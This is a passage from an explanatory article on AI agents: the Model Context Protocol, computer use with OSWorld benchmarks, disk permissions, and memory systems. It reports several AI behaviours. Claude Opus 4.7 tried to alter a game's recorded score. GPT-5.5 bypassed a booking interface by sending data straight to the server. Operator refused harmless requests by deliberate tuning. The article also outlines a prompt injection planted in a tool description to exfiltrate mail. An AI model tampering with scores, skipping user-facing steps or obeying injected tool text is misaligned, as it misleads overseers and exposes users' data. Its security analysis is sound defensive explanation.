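    "name": "send_reply",
    "arguments": {
      "message_id": "m-482",
      "body": "Friday at 10 is perfect!"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0" }
    }
  }
}
```

- The model chose only the tool's name and its arguments. The client added everything else.
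- "Authorization" holds the access token from the sign-in.
- "Mcp-Method" and "Mcp-Name" are routing headers. They repeat two values from the body, so a company's network equipment can act on a request without reading the email inside it. It could let search_email through, for example, and block send_reply. If a header and the body disagree, the server rejects the request.
- "id" lets the client match the server's answer to this request.
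- "_meta" replaces the old introductory exchange. It gives the protocol version, the client's name and the client's optional abilities. "Elicitation" is the ability to put a server's question to the user.

Some servers still need to keep track of something between requests, such as an unfinished draft. They can return a label for it, which the model includes in its next request. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers report in their July 2026 release post that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the label and use it with several tools. It also creates a new security risk, since an attacker who guesses another user's label might open that user's draft. Servers therefore have to check who is making the request and not rely on the label alone.

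### Asking the user in the middle of a call

A server may need an answer from the user before it can finish a call. Previously it had to hold a connection open while it waited. Under the method in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it ends the call and returns a question:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_send": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
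      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Send this reply to anya@example.com?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "send": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["send"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "text-that-only-the-server-can-interpret"
}
```

The client shows the user the question and collects a yes or no. It then resends the original request under a new ID, with the answer and an unchanged copy of "requestState". That field holds whatever the server needs to resume the job, so a different copy of the server can complete it.

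A malicious client could alter the field as it passes through, so the server must check it for tampering whenever a change could affect access or what the server does. The server also has to guard against repeats. An expiry time helps, but if an action must happen only once, the server has to keep its own record of what it has done, or Anya might get the same reply twice.

The mechanism is useful for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. An executive at the database company Supabase wants to use it to ask users to confirm the price of a new project or a query that would delete data. But it protects users only if the server's builder includes such a question, so the host still needs its own approval step for other servers.

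### Stricter authorization, and the cost of changing

The July revision also tightens sign-in. A client that uses many sign-in services could be tricked into sending one service's approval code to another that an attacker controls. The attacker could then exchange the code for access to the user's account. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now check which service issued a response, whenever the response includes that information, and keep the credentials it got from each service separate. Sign-in services are only encouraged to identify themselves in responses, so the check gives no protection when an honest service doesn't. In their draft of the next authorization rules, the protocol's maintainers say they expect to require this identification later.

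The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, says in a post that the ideas behind these changes are not new. People deploying OAuth had recognised them for years, and the revision mainly applies them to agents more carefully.

Old and new versions of MCP cannot process each other's requests without extra work, which worried some of the people interviewed in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. Nate Barbettini of Arcade.dev, who contributes to MCP, said updating custom clients and agents is "not trivial". Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, thought most servers would need little more than a rebuild with the new software. Both versions can run side by side during the changeover, and features that the maintainers plan to retire will keep working for at least 12 months.

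### How widely do people use it?

Anthropic's competitors soon supported the protocol. Colvin told Olvera that he did not think Anthropic expected OpenAI to adopt it or Microsoft to build it into Windows. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* names Google's Gemini among the products that use it. Olvera attributes part of MCP's growth to Anthropic's decision to publish it as open source, which let programmers adapt it for other companies' models.

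In 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The purpose was "vendor-neutral governance", according to the announcement listed on the Model Context Protocol blog. Otherwise, rivals would depend on a standard that Anthropic could change to suit itself. Managers at Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services endorsed the protocol's July 2026 release.

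Programmers can build MCP clients and servers with software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code. The release post puts downloads of MCP's main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts them at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year.

The growth in downloads shows that developers are building much more with MCP, but it is weak evidence of how much of what they build is in use. Downloads do not measure people, working connections or completed tasks. Automated systems often download a package again each time they test or rebuild a program, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads before anyone uses it, while a server with a million users may need the package only once.

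Anthropic says in the same post that its directory lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. At Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, agents now make nearly a fifth of all interactive queries.

A model with a working connection to other software may still not use it reliably. When Olvera tried Claude's connectors in 2025, Claude went through hundreds of her emails to build a spreadsheet of recent Nobel prizewinners. But when she asked it to schedule a dinner with colleagues, it got the start time wrong twice, even though the calendar connection worked.

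### Permissions wider than the task

Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* describes two decisions a user makes when connecting a mailbox to a chatbot. The first gives the connector access to the account, and the second lets the chatbot use particular tools, such as reading email. Privacy International warns that the first usually opens the whole account, even if the user wants only one tool. It adds that people tired of permission screens may tick "always allow" and never think about it again. But it credits MCP with keeping the account's credentials away from the chatbot.

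The first permission can be narrower, because scopes can limit a token to read-only access, but the server's builder decides whether they do. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against scopes that cover every file or every administrative power, because anyone who steals such a token gets all of that access. It advises builders to start with low-risk permissions and request more when the user first needs them.

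Yet when a server doesn't specify which scopes a task needs, the same guidance tells clients to request every scope the server lists. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client rarely knows enough about a service to choose, so the sign-in service and the user should decide on the consent screen. This leaves part of the choice to the tired user whom Privacy International describes. The approach works well only if builders keep their lists of scopes short, as the maintainers ask.

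Volk argues that the protocol should go further, with agents having their own identities and only "a slice of their user's permissions".

### Servers that nobody has checked

A tool's description goes into the model's context, so a malicious server can use it for prompt injection. A weather tool's description might include an instruction to search the user's mailbox first and add the results to the weather request. Because the host has put the weather tool and the mail tools in the same list, a model that followed the instruction could send the user's mail to the weather tool's server.

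A server can attach labels called annotations to its tools, for instance to mark one as read-only or destructive. Annotations help a host decide when to ask for approval, but a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The maintainers therefore say that hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A server can also become malicious after a user has approved it. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions at any time, without any action by the user. A local server changes only when the user installs an update, which gives them a chance to check it, though Schneider thinks few people do.

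Local servers have a different weakness. They run with the same privileges as the host, so a malicious one may be able to read or delete the user's files. The maintainers require any client that installs local servers with one click to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. They also recommend running these servers in a sandbox.

The protocol cannot make applications follow this advice. The specification's overview says that hosts must get the user's consent before using any tool, but adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The consent rule isn't formally binding either, because the specification treats "must" as binding only when it is in capital letters, and here it is in lower case.

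The concession is reasonable, since a standard for messages can't control what the software at either end does with them. But it means that two products can both support MCP and protect their users very differently. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, describes gaps that need closing before anyone can safely use MCP where security is critical. According to TechInformed's summary, these include weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited logging, and the agency attributes much of the risk to how people implement the protocol.

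### Late sign-in, and what comes next

The Model Context Protocol began as a way for one desktop application to use programs on the same computer, where sign-in mattered less. Companies started connecting it to online accounts before its sign-in rules were settled. Its June 2025 specification required servers to publish where clients could sign in. That September, Colvin told Olvera that many servers were still behind in adding authentication.

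He accepted part of the criticism, saying, "We could have been more deliberate about designing an authentication system." But he thought it unrealistic to expect dozens of companies to adopt a new feature within a few months, and said that MCP was moving very fast compared with most protocols. That is a fair defence of the maintainers, but people whose mailboxes were connected to servers without the new feature were still at risk.

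Authorization remains optional in MCP. Without it, a server may be unable to identify the user behind a request, and if the server has broad permissions of its own, it may use them for the wrong person. Large companies have a related problem tracing who did what. Keirstead described a firm whose 100,000 employees all use AI to reach internal systems, and called its ability to trace their actions "a total disaster". An optional extension that became stable in 2026 lets a company manage its employees' MCP access from one place. That should help control who gets access, but companies still need logs that record whether a person or an agent took each action.

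In their roadmap of August 22, 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that their sign-in system assumes a person with a browser. But an agent may be working overnight while its user is away, or handing part of a job to a second agent that should have less access. Existing servers often rely on pasted-in keys or long-lived credentials, both useful to a thief. The maintainers plan to give agents identities that servers can recognise, and to finish a method that makes a stolen token useless without a matching secret key.

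MCP's maintainers have also begun work on file transfers. MCP has no standard way to move a large PDF through a tool call, so developers have to invent their own. A draft extension, announced on the Model Context Protocol blog on November 10, 2026, would send the file straight to its destination while the model handled only details such as its type and size. The host would get the user's approval first, or apply a preset policy if no user was present. The maintainers hope to finish the extension before the end of the year.

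The day after that announcement, they moved the specification to a fixed schedule of two releases a year. The next release is due on March 30, 2027. Any proposal that isn't ready by then, including those on agent identity, will have to wait for a later version.

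## How does a model operate a computer?

Most software has no MCP server, and much of it never will. A small café may take bookings only through a form on its website, and a company may still run an accounting program that nobody has updated in ten years. But nearly every program made for people displays its output on a screen and responds to a mouse and keyboard, so a model that can read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard needs no help from the program's makers. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* describes this as a benefit of the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, because businesses won't necessarily need special APIs or connectors to automate parts of their work.

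Developers call this computer use. It lets a model use software it has no direct connection to, but it takes more skill. The model has to read a screen designed for people, find the right button among dozens and notice when something has gone wrong.

### Look, click, look again

A computer-use agent follows the same cycle as any other tool-using agent, except that most of what it gets back is pictures. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, sometimes with a text description of what is on the screen. The model works out what to do next and writes a request, which might look like this:

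```json
{ "action": "left_click", "coordinate": [640, 412] }
```

The harness moves the pointer to a spot 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 412 from the top, and clicks. It then takes another screenshot to show the model what the click did. Other requests make the harness type text, press a key or scroll. According to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), every computer-use product so far has relied on this loop.

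Clicking the right spot on a screen is difficult for a model. ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well a model can find on-screen controls. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on it, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At that accuracy, an agent would make thirty clicks without a miss only about one time in ten (0.927³⁰ ≈ 0.10). Everyday screens may well be easier than the ones in the test, but an agent still needs to check the screen after each action and correct its mistakes.

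The model also sees nothing between screenshots. It can miss a warning that appears for only a second, and a button can move after the screenshot but before the harness clicks.

### Booking a table

Suppose it is late October and Anya has agreed to coffee at 10 on Friday, 6 November. The café takes bookings only through its website. The user writes dates with the day first, but the website expects the month first. A made-up agent might proceed like this:

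| What the screenshot shows | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| An empty booking form, already set to two people | Clicks the name box and types the user's name |
| The name in the right box | Clicks the date box and types 06/11 |
| The date box with 06/11 in it | Clicks the spot where it sees the time menu |
| A cookie notice, which has just loaded and pushed the form down; the time menu is still closed | Closes the notice |
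| The form, back in its old position | Opens the time menu, picks 10:00 and presses "Continue" |
| A red message: "Please choose a date in the future" | Works out that the site read the date as 11 June, and replaces it with 11/06 |
| A summary: Friday, November 6, 10:00, two people | Asks the user whether to confirm, then presses "Book" |
| "Your table is booked" | Tells the user |

The agent made two mistakes and recovered from both because it looked at the screen again. It was lucky with the second, since the website rejected the date. If the coffee had been on 11 December, the agent would have typed 11/12, and the website would have accepted it as 12 November. The agent could then have caught the mistake only by comparing the summary page with the user's request.

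If the café had offered a booking tool, the model could have done all this with one request.

### When the screen is the wrong choice

An agent can often avoid screenshots by reading a page's underlying structure. A browser stores each page as a set of labelled parts, such as headings, boxes and buttons. Operating systems keep a similar description of other programs, called an accessibility tree, which screen readers use to help blind people. An agent with this description can find the button named "Book" wherever it is, so the cookie notice would not have caused a problem. The agent also gets the exact text instead of reading it from a picture. For ordinary web forms, this is usually faster and more reliable than using screenshots. It works badly when developers have left out the labels, or when a program draws its controls as part of an image, as many games do.

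The command line is better still for some jobs. The model writes a command, and the computer returns text. One command can rename 500 photos, which might take more than a thousand clicks with a mouse. But many programs can't be controlled by commands, and a command's output may not show that text runs off the edge of a slide.

Some tasks are hard to do through a screen, as OpenAI found when it tested Operator, its first computer-use product. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that browsed well but struggled to edit code and use a terminal. When it had to copy a password-like key or a Bitcoin address, it nearly always read the characters from the screen and retyped them instead of copying and pasting, and it often got some wrong. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed instructions, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, succeeded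 in 86%. In another test, Operator had to report the first 60 letters of an Ebola virus's genome. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right answer.

Newer agents switch between these methods, and Steelman Labs thinks they avoid the screen too much. In one of its examples, from the OSWorld 2.0 test described below, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite through a website. It read the site's source code, found the internal address where the booking page sends its data, and sent the reservation there directly. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to change its recorded score to 150.

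Steelman Labs argues that agents take these detours because they are bad at clicking, and that a person would find the click far easier than the detour. It also argues that larger models won't fix this, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it is building a separate component to handle the clicking. In *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) blame other weaknesses. They found that agents carried out individual actions well but lost track of the user's requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

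The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that writes a script whenever an interface is awkward will seldom fail at clicking, even if it is bad at it. These workarounds also matter to the user even when they succeed. A booking page might warn that a room is non-refundable, and an agent that sends its request straight to the server may never see the warning.

### From a virtual machine to the user's own files

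Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024. Developers could have Claude operate a whole desktop, but Anthropic advised them to use a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with few privileges and no sensitive data. If Claude deleted the wrong folder, the developer could discard the virtual machine and start another.

Anthropic acknowledged that the feature was slow and made many mistakes, and said it was releasing it early to get feedback from developers. It also argued that it was safer to introduce computer use while models were still fairly limited, and start dealing with the problems then, than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. The argument is sensible, because running a weak agent in a virtual machine can reveal mistakes with little harm. But it justifies an early release only if the safeguards then improve as fast as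 the models do.

Computer use also lifted an older restriction on submitting forms. OpenAI had kept WebGPT and ChatGPT's first browser from doing this, but an agent that can click and type can submit almost any form.

OpenAI released Operator to a limited group of users on January 23, 2025. It worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, where it could order groceries or book a restaurant while the user watched. In training, it first learned to read a screen and click accurately from examples, including demonstrations by people. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and cope with surprises. Its ability to recover from errors such as a rejected date came mostly from this second stage.

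Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 requests like those it expected from users, and the model made 13 harmful or annoying mistakes. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from large numbers of emails, ordered the wrong food, and set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.

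OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask the user before completing an action with outside effects. OpenAI estimated that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8%, the user would get no warning, and even when Operator asks, confirmation only helps if the user reads the question.

OpenAI imposed stricter limits on some tasks. Operator refused to make bank transactions or trade shares, and sites such as email triggered the same Watch Mode as in ChatGPT agent. Operator was also overcautious. On standard tests that include harmless requests resembling harmful ones, it avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, versus 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately tuned the first release that way.

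Since then, developers have moved agents from these separate computers to the user's own. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw manage files, run code and operate desktop applications for their users, according to XLANG Lab and its collaborators. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra's ability to use the customer's computer when it launched the model, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

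An agent on the user's own computer has access to the user's real documents, and often to a browser that is already logged in to the user's accounts, so it can do much more without anyone uploading a file or typing a password. But the user can't delete that computer and start a new one, as they could with a virtual machine.

### What OSWorld asks of an agent

Researchers introduced OSWorld in 2024 to measure how well agents use a real desktop. It has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Each starts with an instruction in ordinary English and a saved copy of a virtual machine, with certain files and programs already open. The agent sees screenshots, sometimes with an accessibility tree, and uses the mouse and keyboard, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). A script then checks the machine, and the agent passes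 or fails with no partial credit. For example, if the task was to save a spreadsheet under a new name, the script can look for the file.

Early agents did poorly. Claude scored 14.9% in 2024, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the best scores at around 30% in July 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, and GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7%. R&D World (2026) compiled both figures from the companies' own documents.

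But those tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes each. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0 (also called OSWorld-V2), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents needed around 30 steps per task in the original test, while the leading agents needed more than 250 in the new one.

One task asks the agent to submit an expense claim. It has to follow instructions in a PDF, use an old-fashioned reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the order through email and a bank account. An employee detail is missing from the instructions, so the agent has to find it in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what it needs to do. Two of the records disagree in a way that only the user can resolve, and the agent has to realise that it should ask. (The "user" is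 another program, which knows only the facts that the researchers have given it.)

Real websites change their layouts and often block automated visitors. To make the test repeatable, the researchers built their own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat services. The copies make the test fairer, but they also remove one of the obstacles an agent would meet in practice.

OSWorld 2.0 gives two scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the claim has the right amount and the right receipt attached. The partial score is the average share of credit an agent earns per task. Binary accuracy, as Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* calls it, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that fills in the whole claim but attaches the wrong receipt could earn most of the partial credit, but the task wouldn't count towards its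 binary accuracy.

Scripts determine most of the score. An AI model determines the other 11.53% by judging things like whether an email is suitable for its recipient. The researchers looked for ways to get credit without doing what the user asked. But because the score depends on the final result, an agent can often succeed by sending data straight to a website's server, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is good with a mouse.

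### Is computer use solved?

In July 2026, Steelman Labs called computer use "far from solved" because the best model completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026), that read, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." News reports put Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score at 72.6%. Agents appear to have more than tripled their success rate in two months.

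The 20.6% and 72.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is binary accuracy, the share of tasks completed, and the second is a partial score. Claude Opus 4.8, the June model that completed 20.6% of the tasks, had a partial score of 54.8%. TechRadar and ETV Bharat reported the 72.6% without mentioning that it included partial credit, although OpenAI's table is labelled correctly.

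Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, gives both scores and so makes a better comparison:

| Model | Tested by | Version of the tasks | Partial score | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab, June | Original | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September | August version, offline tasks only | 65.7% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September | August version, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given |
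| Claude Opus 5 | XLANG Lab, cited by OpenAI in September | August version, offline tasks only | 70.2% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | August version with further corrections | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | August version with further corrections | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Agents improved a great deal over the summer, with the best published completion rate roughly doubling from 20.6% to 41.7%. Some of that may come from corrections to faulty tasks, and Anthropic warns against comparing its results directly with earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored about five points higher in Anthropic's test than in the one OpenAI cites, which gives a rough idea of how much the test conditions matter. That difference is too small to explain most of the rise since June, but it is about as large as the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the table doesn't show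 which of those two is better.

The newer model, Fable 5.1, also tends to get further before it fails. On tasks it doesn't finish, it earns about 62% of the credit on average, compared with about 43% for Opus 4.8. A completed task earns full credit, so the average for unfinished tasks is the partial score minus the completion rate, divided by the share of tasks left unfinished. For Opus 4.8, that is (54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4.

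How much that helps depends on the job. A presentation that is 62% right may save its owner an afternoon, but an accounts department will probably return an expense claim with that many mistakes. An agent that doesn't check its own work also won't tell the user which parts are wrong. XLANG Lab's researchers found that agents used less than 7% of their actions to find and fix their own errors.

Fable 5.1 might have done slightly better without its safety restrictions. Anthropic left them on during the test, and the model scored zero on any task they interrupted.

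The number of steps an agent may take also affects the results. The scores above are from runs of up to 500 steps. With a limit of 150, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7%, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 20.3%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). In that test, GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once, while Opus 4.7 used the standard setting. With a limit of 500, the Claude models completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 but used far more computing.

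Agents, which Steelman Labs also criticized as slow, are getting faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are faster than a typical person, who takes about 96 minutes, but OpenAI's times come from simulations and exclude tasks that need internet access.

The claim that computer use is largely solved is therefore reasonable for tasks that take a few minutes, such as filling in the café's form. On work that takes a person an hour or two, the best agents with published completion rates still get something wrong in most attempts. Steelman Labs' 20.6% figure is out of date, but its headline was still defensible in September.

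As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published OSWorld 2.0 results for three newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The nearest substitute is Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with several steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had listed at 59.3% in September. If that figure still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra is at about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 at about 59%. These too are partial scores, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The two models' scores also cover slightly different tasks, because the leaderboard dropped nine of Fable 5.2's 122 results after another model had finished the work. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2, which may matter more to many customers than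 the 5.5 points.

### Access to the whole disk

An agent on someone's own computer can reach only the files that the operating system allows. On a Mac, the user can give an application access to particular places, such as the Desktop or Downloads folder. A much broader permission, Full Disk Access, covers all the computer's files, including the data of other applications such as Mail, Messages and Safari (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). Apple intended it for programs like backup software, which have to copy everything. An application can't grant itself this permission, so the user has to switch it on in the settings.

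Giving an agent access to a user's files is much riskier for the user than giving backup software the same permission. Backup software only copies a private message, while an agent can read it, combine it with something from another file and act on the result. The message may also contain a prompt injection that the agent could follow.

Agents such as OpenClaw, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. In September 2026, Inc. columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had read his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have agreed, because Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. Both could be telling the truth, since a person can easily switch on a setting with a dull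 name without realising that it includes their messages.

Apple responded soon afterwards, without naming Meta. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that it would require "very explicit user action" in future. It also pointed out that anyone who exchanges messages with those users loses privacy too, without being asked.

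The new controls appeared in November in a test version of the Mac's operating system, macOS 27.3 beta 2. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a pop-up warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the application. The user has to review and accept a list of what the application will be able to do, including "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data". Apple had not said when the controls would reach everyone.

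This should help people like Aten, who don't know what they are agreeing to. It will do less for those who know and want the agent to work anyway, because the permission is as broad as before. A user who wants an agent to search old emails through Full Disk Access must also expose everything else on the disk. Some people instead run their agent on a separate computer, and Engadget reports that this has contributed to Mac Mini shortages. A separate computer protects the files on the main one, but not any email or bank account the user logs in to on the new one.

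Google may soon ask users for even broader access to their computers. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* reports that the website TestingCatalog found an unreleased setting in Gemini for the Mac. It would let Gemini read, change or delete files anywhere on the computer, including other users' files. Gemini could also send data over the internet and control applications such as Mail and Messages without asking each time. Google had not switched the setting on when ITPro wrote about it, and did not respond to a request for comment.

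With the setting on, Gemini would still ask before it bought anything, created an account, accepted legal terms or changed sensitive information about the user. That list doesn't include sending an email or deleting a file. In January 2025, when Operator could work only inside a browser, OpenAI had it ask before sending or deleting emails.

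## How are models given memory?

Companies give models memory by storing text outside the model and putting some of it back into later conversations. Without this, an agent can have access to every file on a computer and still have no record of what its user told it last week. The model doesn't change, so some critics say that it can consult notes but still can't learn.

### Why a model forgets

A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Using the model doesn't change them. If a user mentions that they have become vegetarian, the remark is in that conversation's context window, but the next conversation starts without it.

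A long enough conversation also fills the window. Developers measure windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 3 has a window of a million tokens, enough for several novels, but Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* says that one person's emails and photos often exceed it "by orders of magnitude". The harness therefore has to select what goes into the window.

### A preference from March

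Suppose a user asks for a recipe in March and mentions that they have become vegetarian. In May they mention that they are eating fish again. In June they ask the assistant to book a restaurant for dinner with Anya, and say nothing about food. There are at least five ways to give the model the user's current preference.

If the window is long enough, the harness can include every past conversation, so the model has both remarks in order. But the model has to process three months of chat before each answer, which costs money, and it may still overlook one sentence about fish.

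The harness can instead have a model summarise the old text and keep only the summary. The summary should record that the user eats fish but not meat, but if it covers the recipe and omits that remark, the model will have no sign in June that anything is missing. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, condenses long sessions in this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that it would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

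Saved notes are short facts about the user. ChatGPT's first version of them used a tool called "bio", as Willison explains in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Whatever the model wrote to that tool appeared in the context of later conversations, so a note saying "User is vegetarian" would be there without anyone having to look for it. But the model has to write the note first. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the early system depended on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something, so it could easily have missed a passing remark about a recipe. Someone or something also has to correct the note if it stops being true.

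With search, the harness keeps the old conversations and retrieves passages when they seem relevant. The search usually compares passages by meaning. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. A search for "dinner with Anya" might find the March recipe, or only earlier dinners with Anya. If it finds both remarks about food, it may present them together without showing which is newer.

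An agent can also write its own files and reread them. It might start a file on food in March, correct it in May and reread it in June. This works if the agent opens the file when it is relevant. Claude's memory has worked roughly this way since August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can also read and edit.

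Products mix these methods. OpenAI uses a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through past chats and updates a text description of the user for the model to read. After a trip, for example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

### Which methods work?

Many memory tests consist of questions about old conversations. One of the best known, LongMemEval, has 500 questions, each with a history averaging about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026). A history that size now fits in Gemini 3's context window, so a model could take the test with no memory system at all. The test also includes few changes for a model to track, because it spreads updates to a fact over at most two sessions, according to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026).

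In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents act on what they have stored. The agents handled customer support, IT operations and personal errands. A simulated user mentioned a fact in one session, and the agent had to use it in a tool call in a later session. In the hardest tasks, the fact, such as the user's diet, changed between the two sessions. Without memory, agents completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session.

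The table gives results for GPT-4.1 mini on tasks where the fact had changed. The ranges cover the three kinds of work, and the costs are for the easiest customer-support tasks.

| Method | Tasks completed | Cost, compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every past conversation in the window | 95–100% | 2.7 times |
| Notes that overwrite outdated facts | 75–100% | 1.4 times |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% | 2.1 times |
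| Notes and search together | 50–80% | 2.4 times |
| Search by meaning | 35–70% | 1.6 times |

Search did worst because it returned old and new facts together. Adding it to the notes made them less reliable, since it brought back facts that the notes had already replaced. Even successful retrieval was often not enough. In 55 cases the search found the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. (The real number may be slightly higher, because the scoring program sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.)

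Even with the full record, agents completed only 60% of customer-support tasks that required them to combine several facts.

How well someone builds a method can matter more than which method they choose. A summary that just cut off the older text scored 0–15% on the changed facts, while one that a model rewrote scored 70–100%. Mishra and Mishra built their own version of each method, so their results don't rank ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most of the models they used are now old, though a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

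OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT suggest large gains in memory. Its score for taking account of the user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. However, OpenAI wrote and graded these tests itself, and ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preferences test, the one most like the restaurant booking. Small differences between rival products' scores probably mean little, because *CMI-Mem* (2026) found that on another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the choice of scoring method had a sizable effect on which system scored best.

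### Memory becomes the default

OpenAI began testing saved notes with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024, launched the feature that April and had extended it to free users by September. The larger change came on April 10, 2025, when ChatGPT started drawing on all of a user's past conversations, according to the dated updates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Paying users got this first, and free users received a lighter version in June. A year later OpenAI released its improved dreaming system. The company said it could practically offer the system to free users too because it had cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of the earlier amount.

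Google gave Gemini memory in similar stages. Gemini could save facts on request from November 2024, according to Android Central's *Google's 'Saved Info' for Gemini can remember what you want, just ask*, and could recall past chats from February 2025, as Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. Both features went to paying subscribers first. In August 2025 Gemini began learning preferences from past chats automatically, and Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* says this setting is on by default. But when Google let Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search in January 2026, it left those connections off until the user turned them on.

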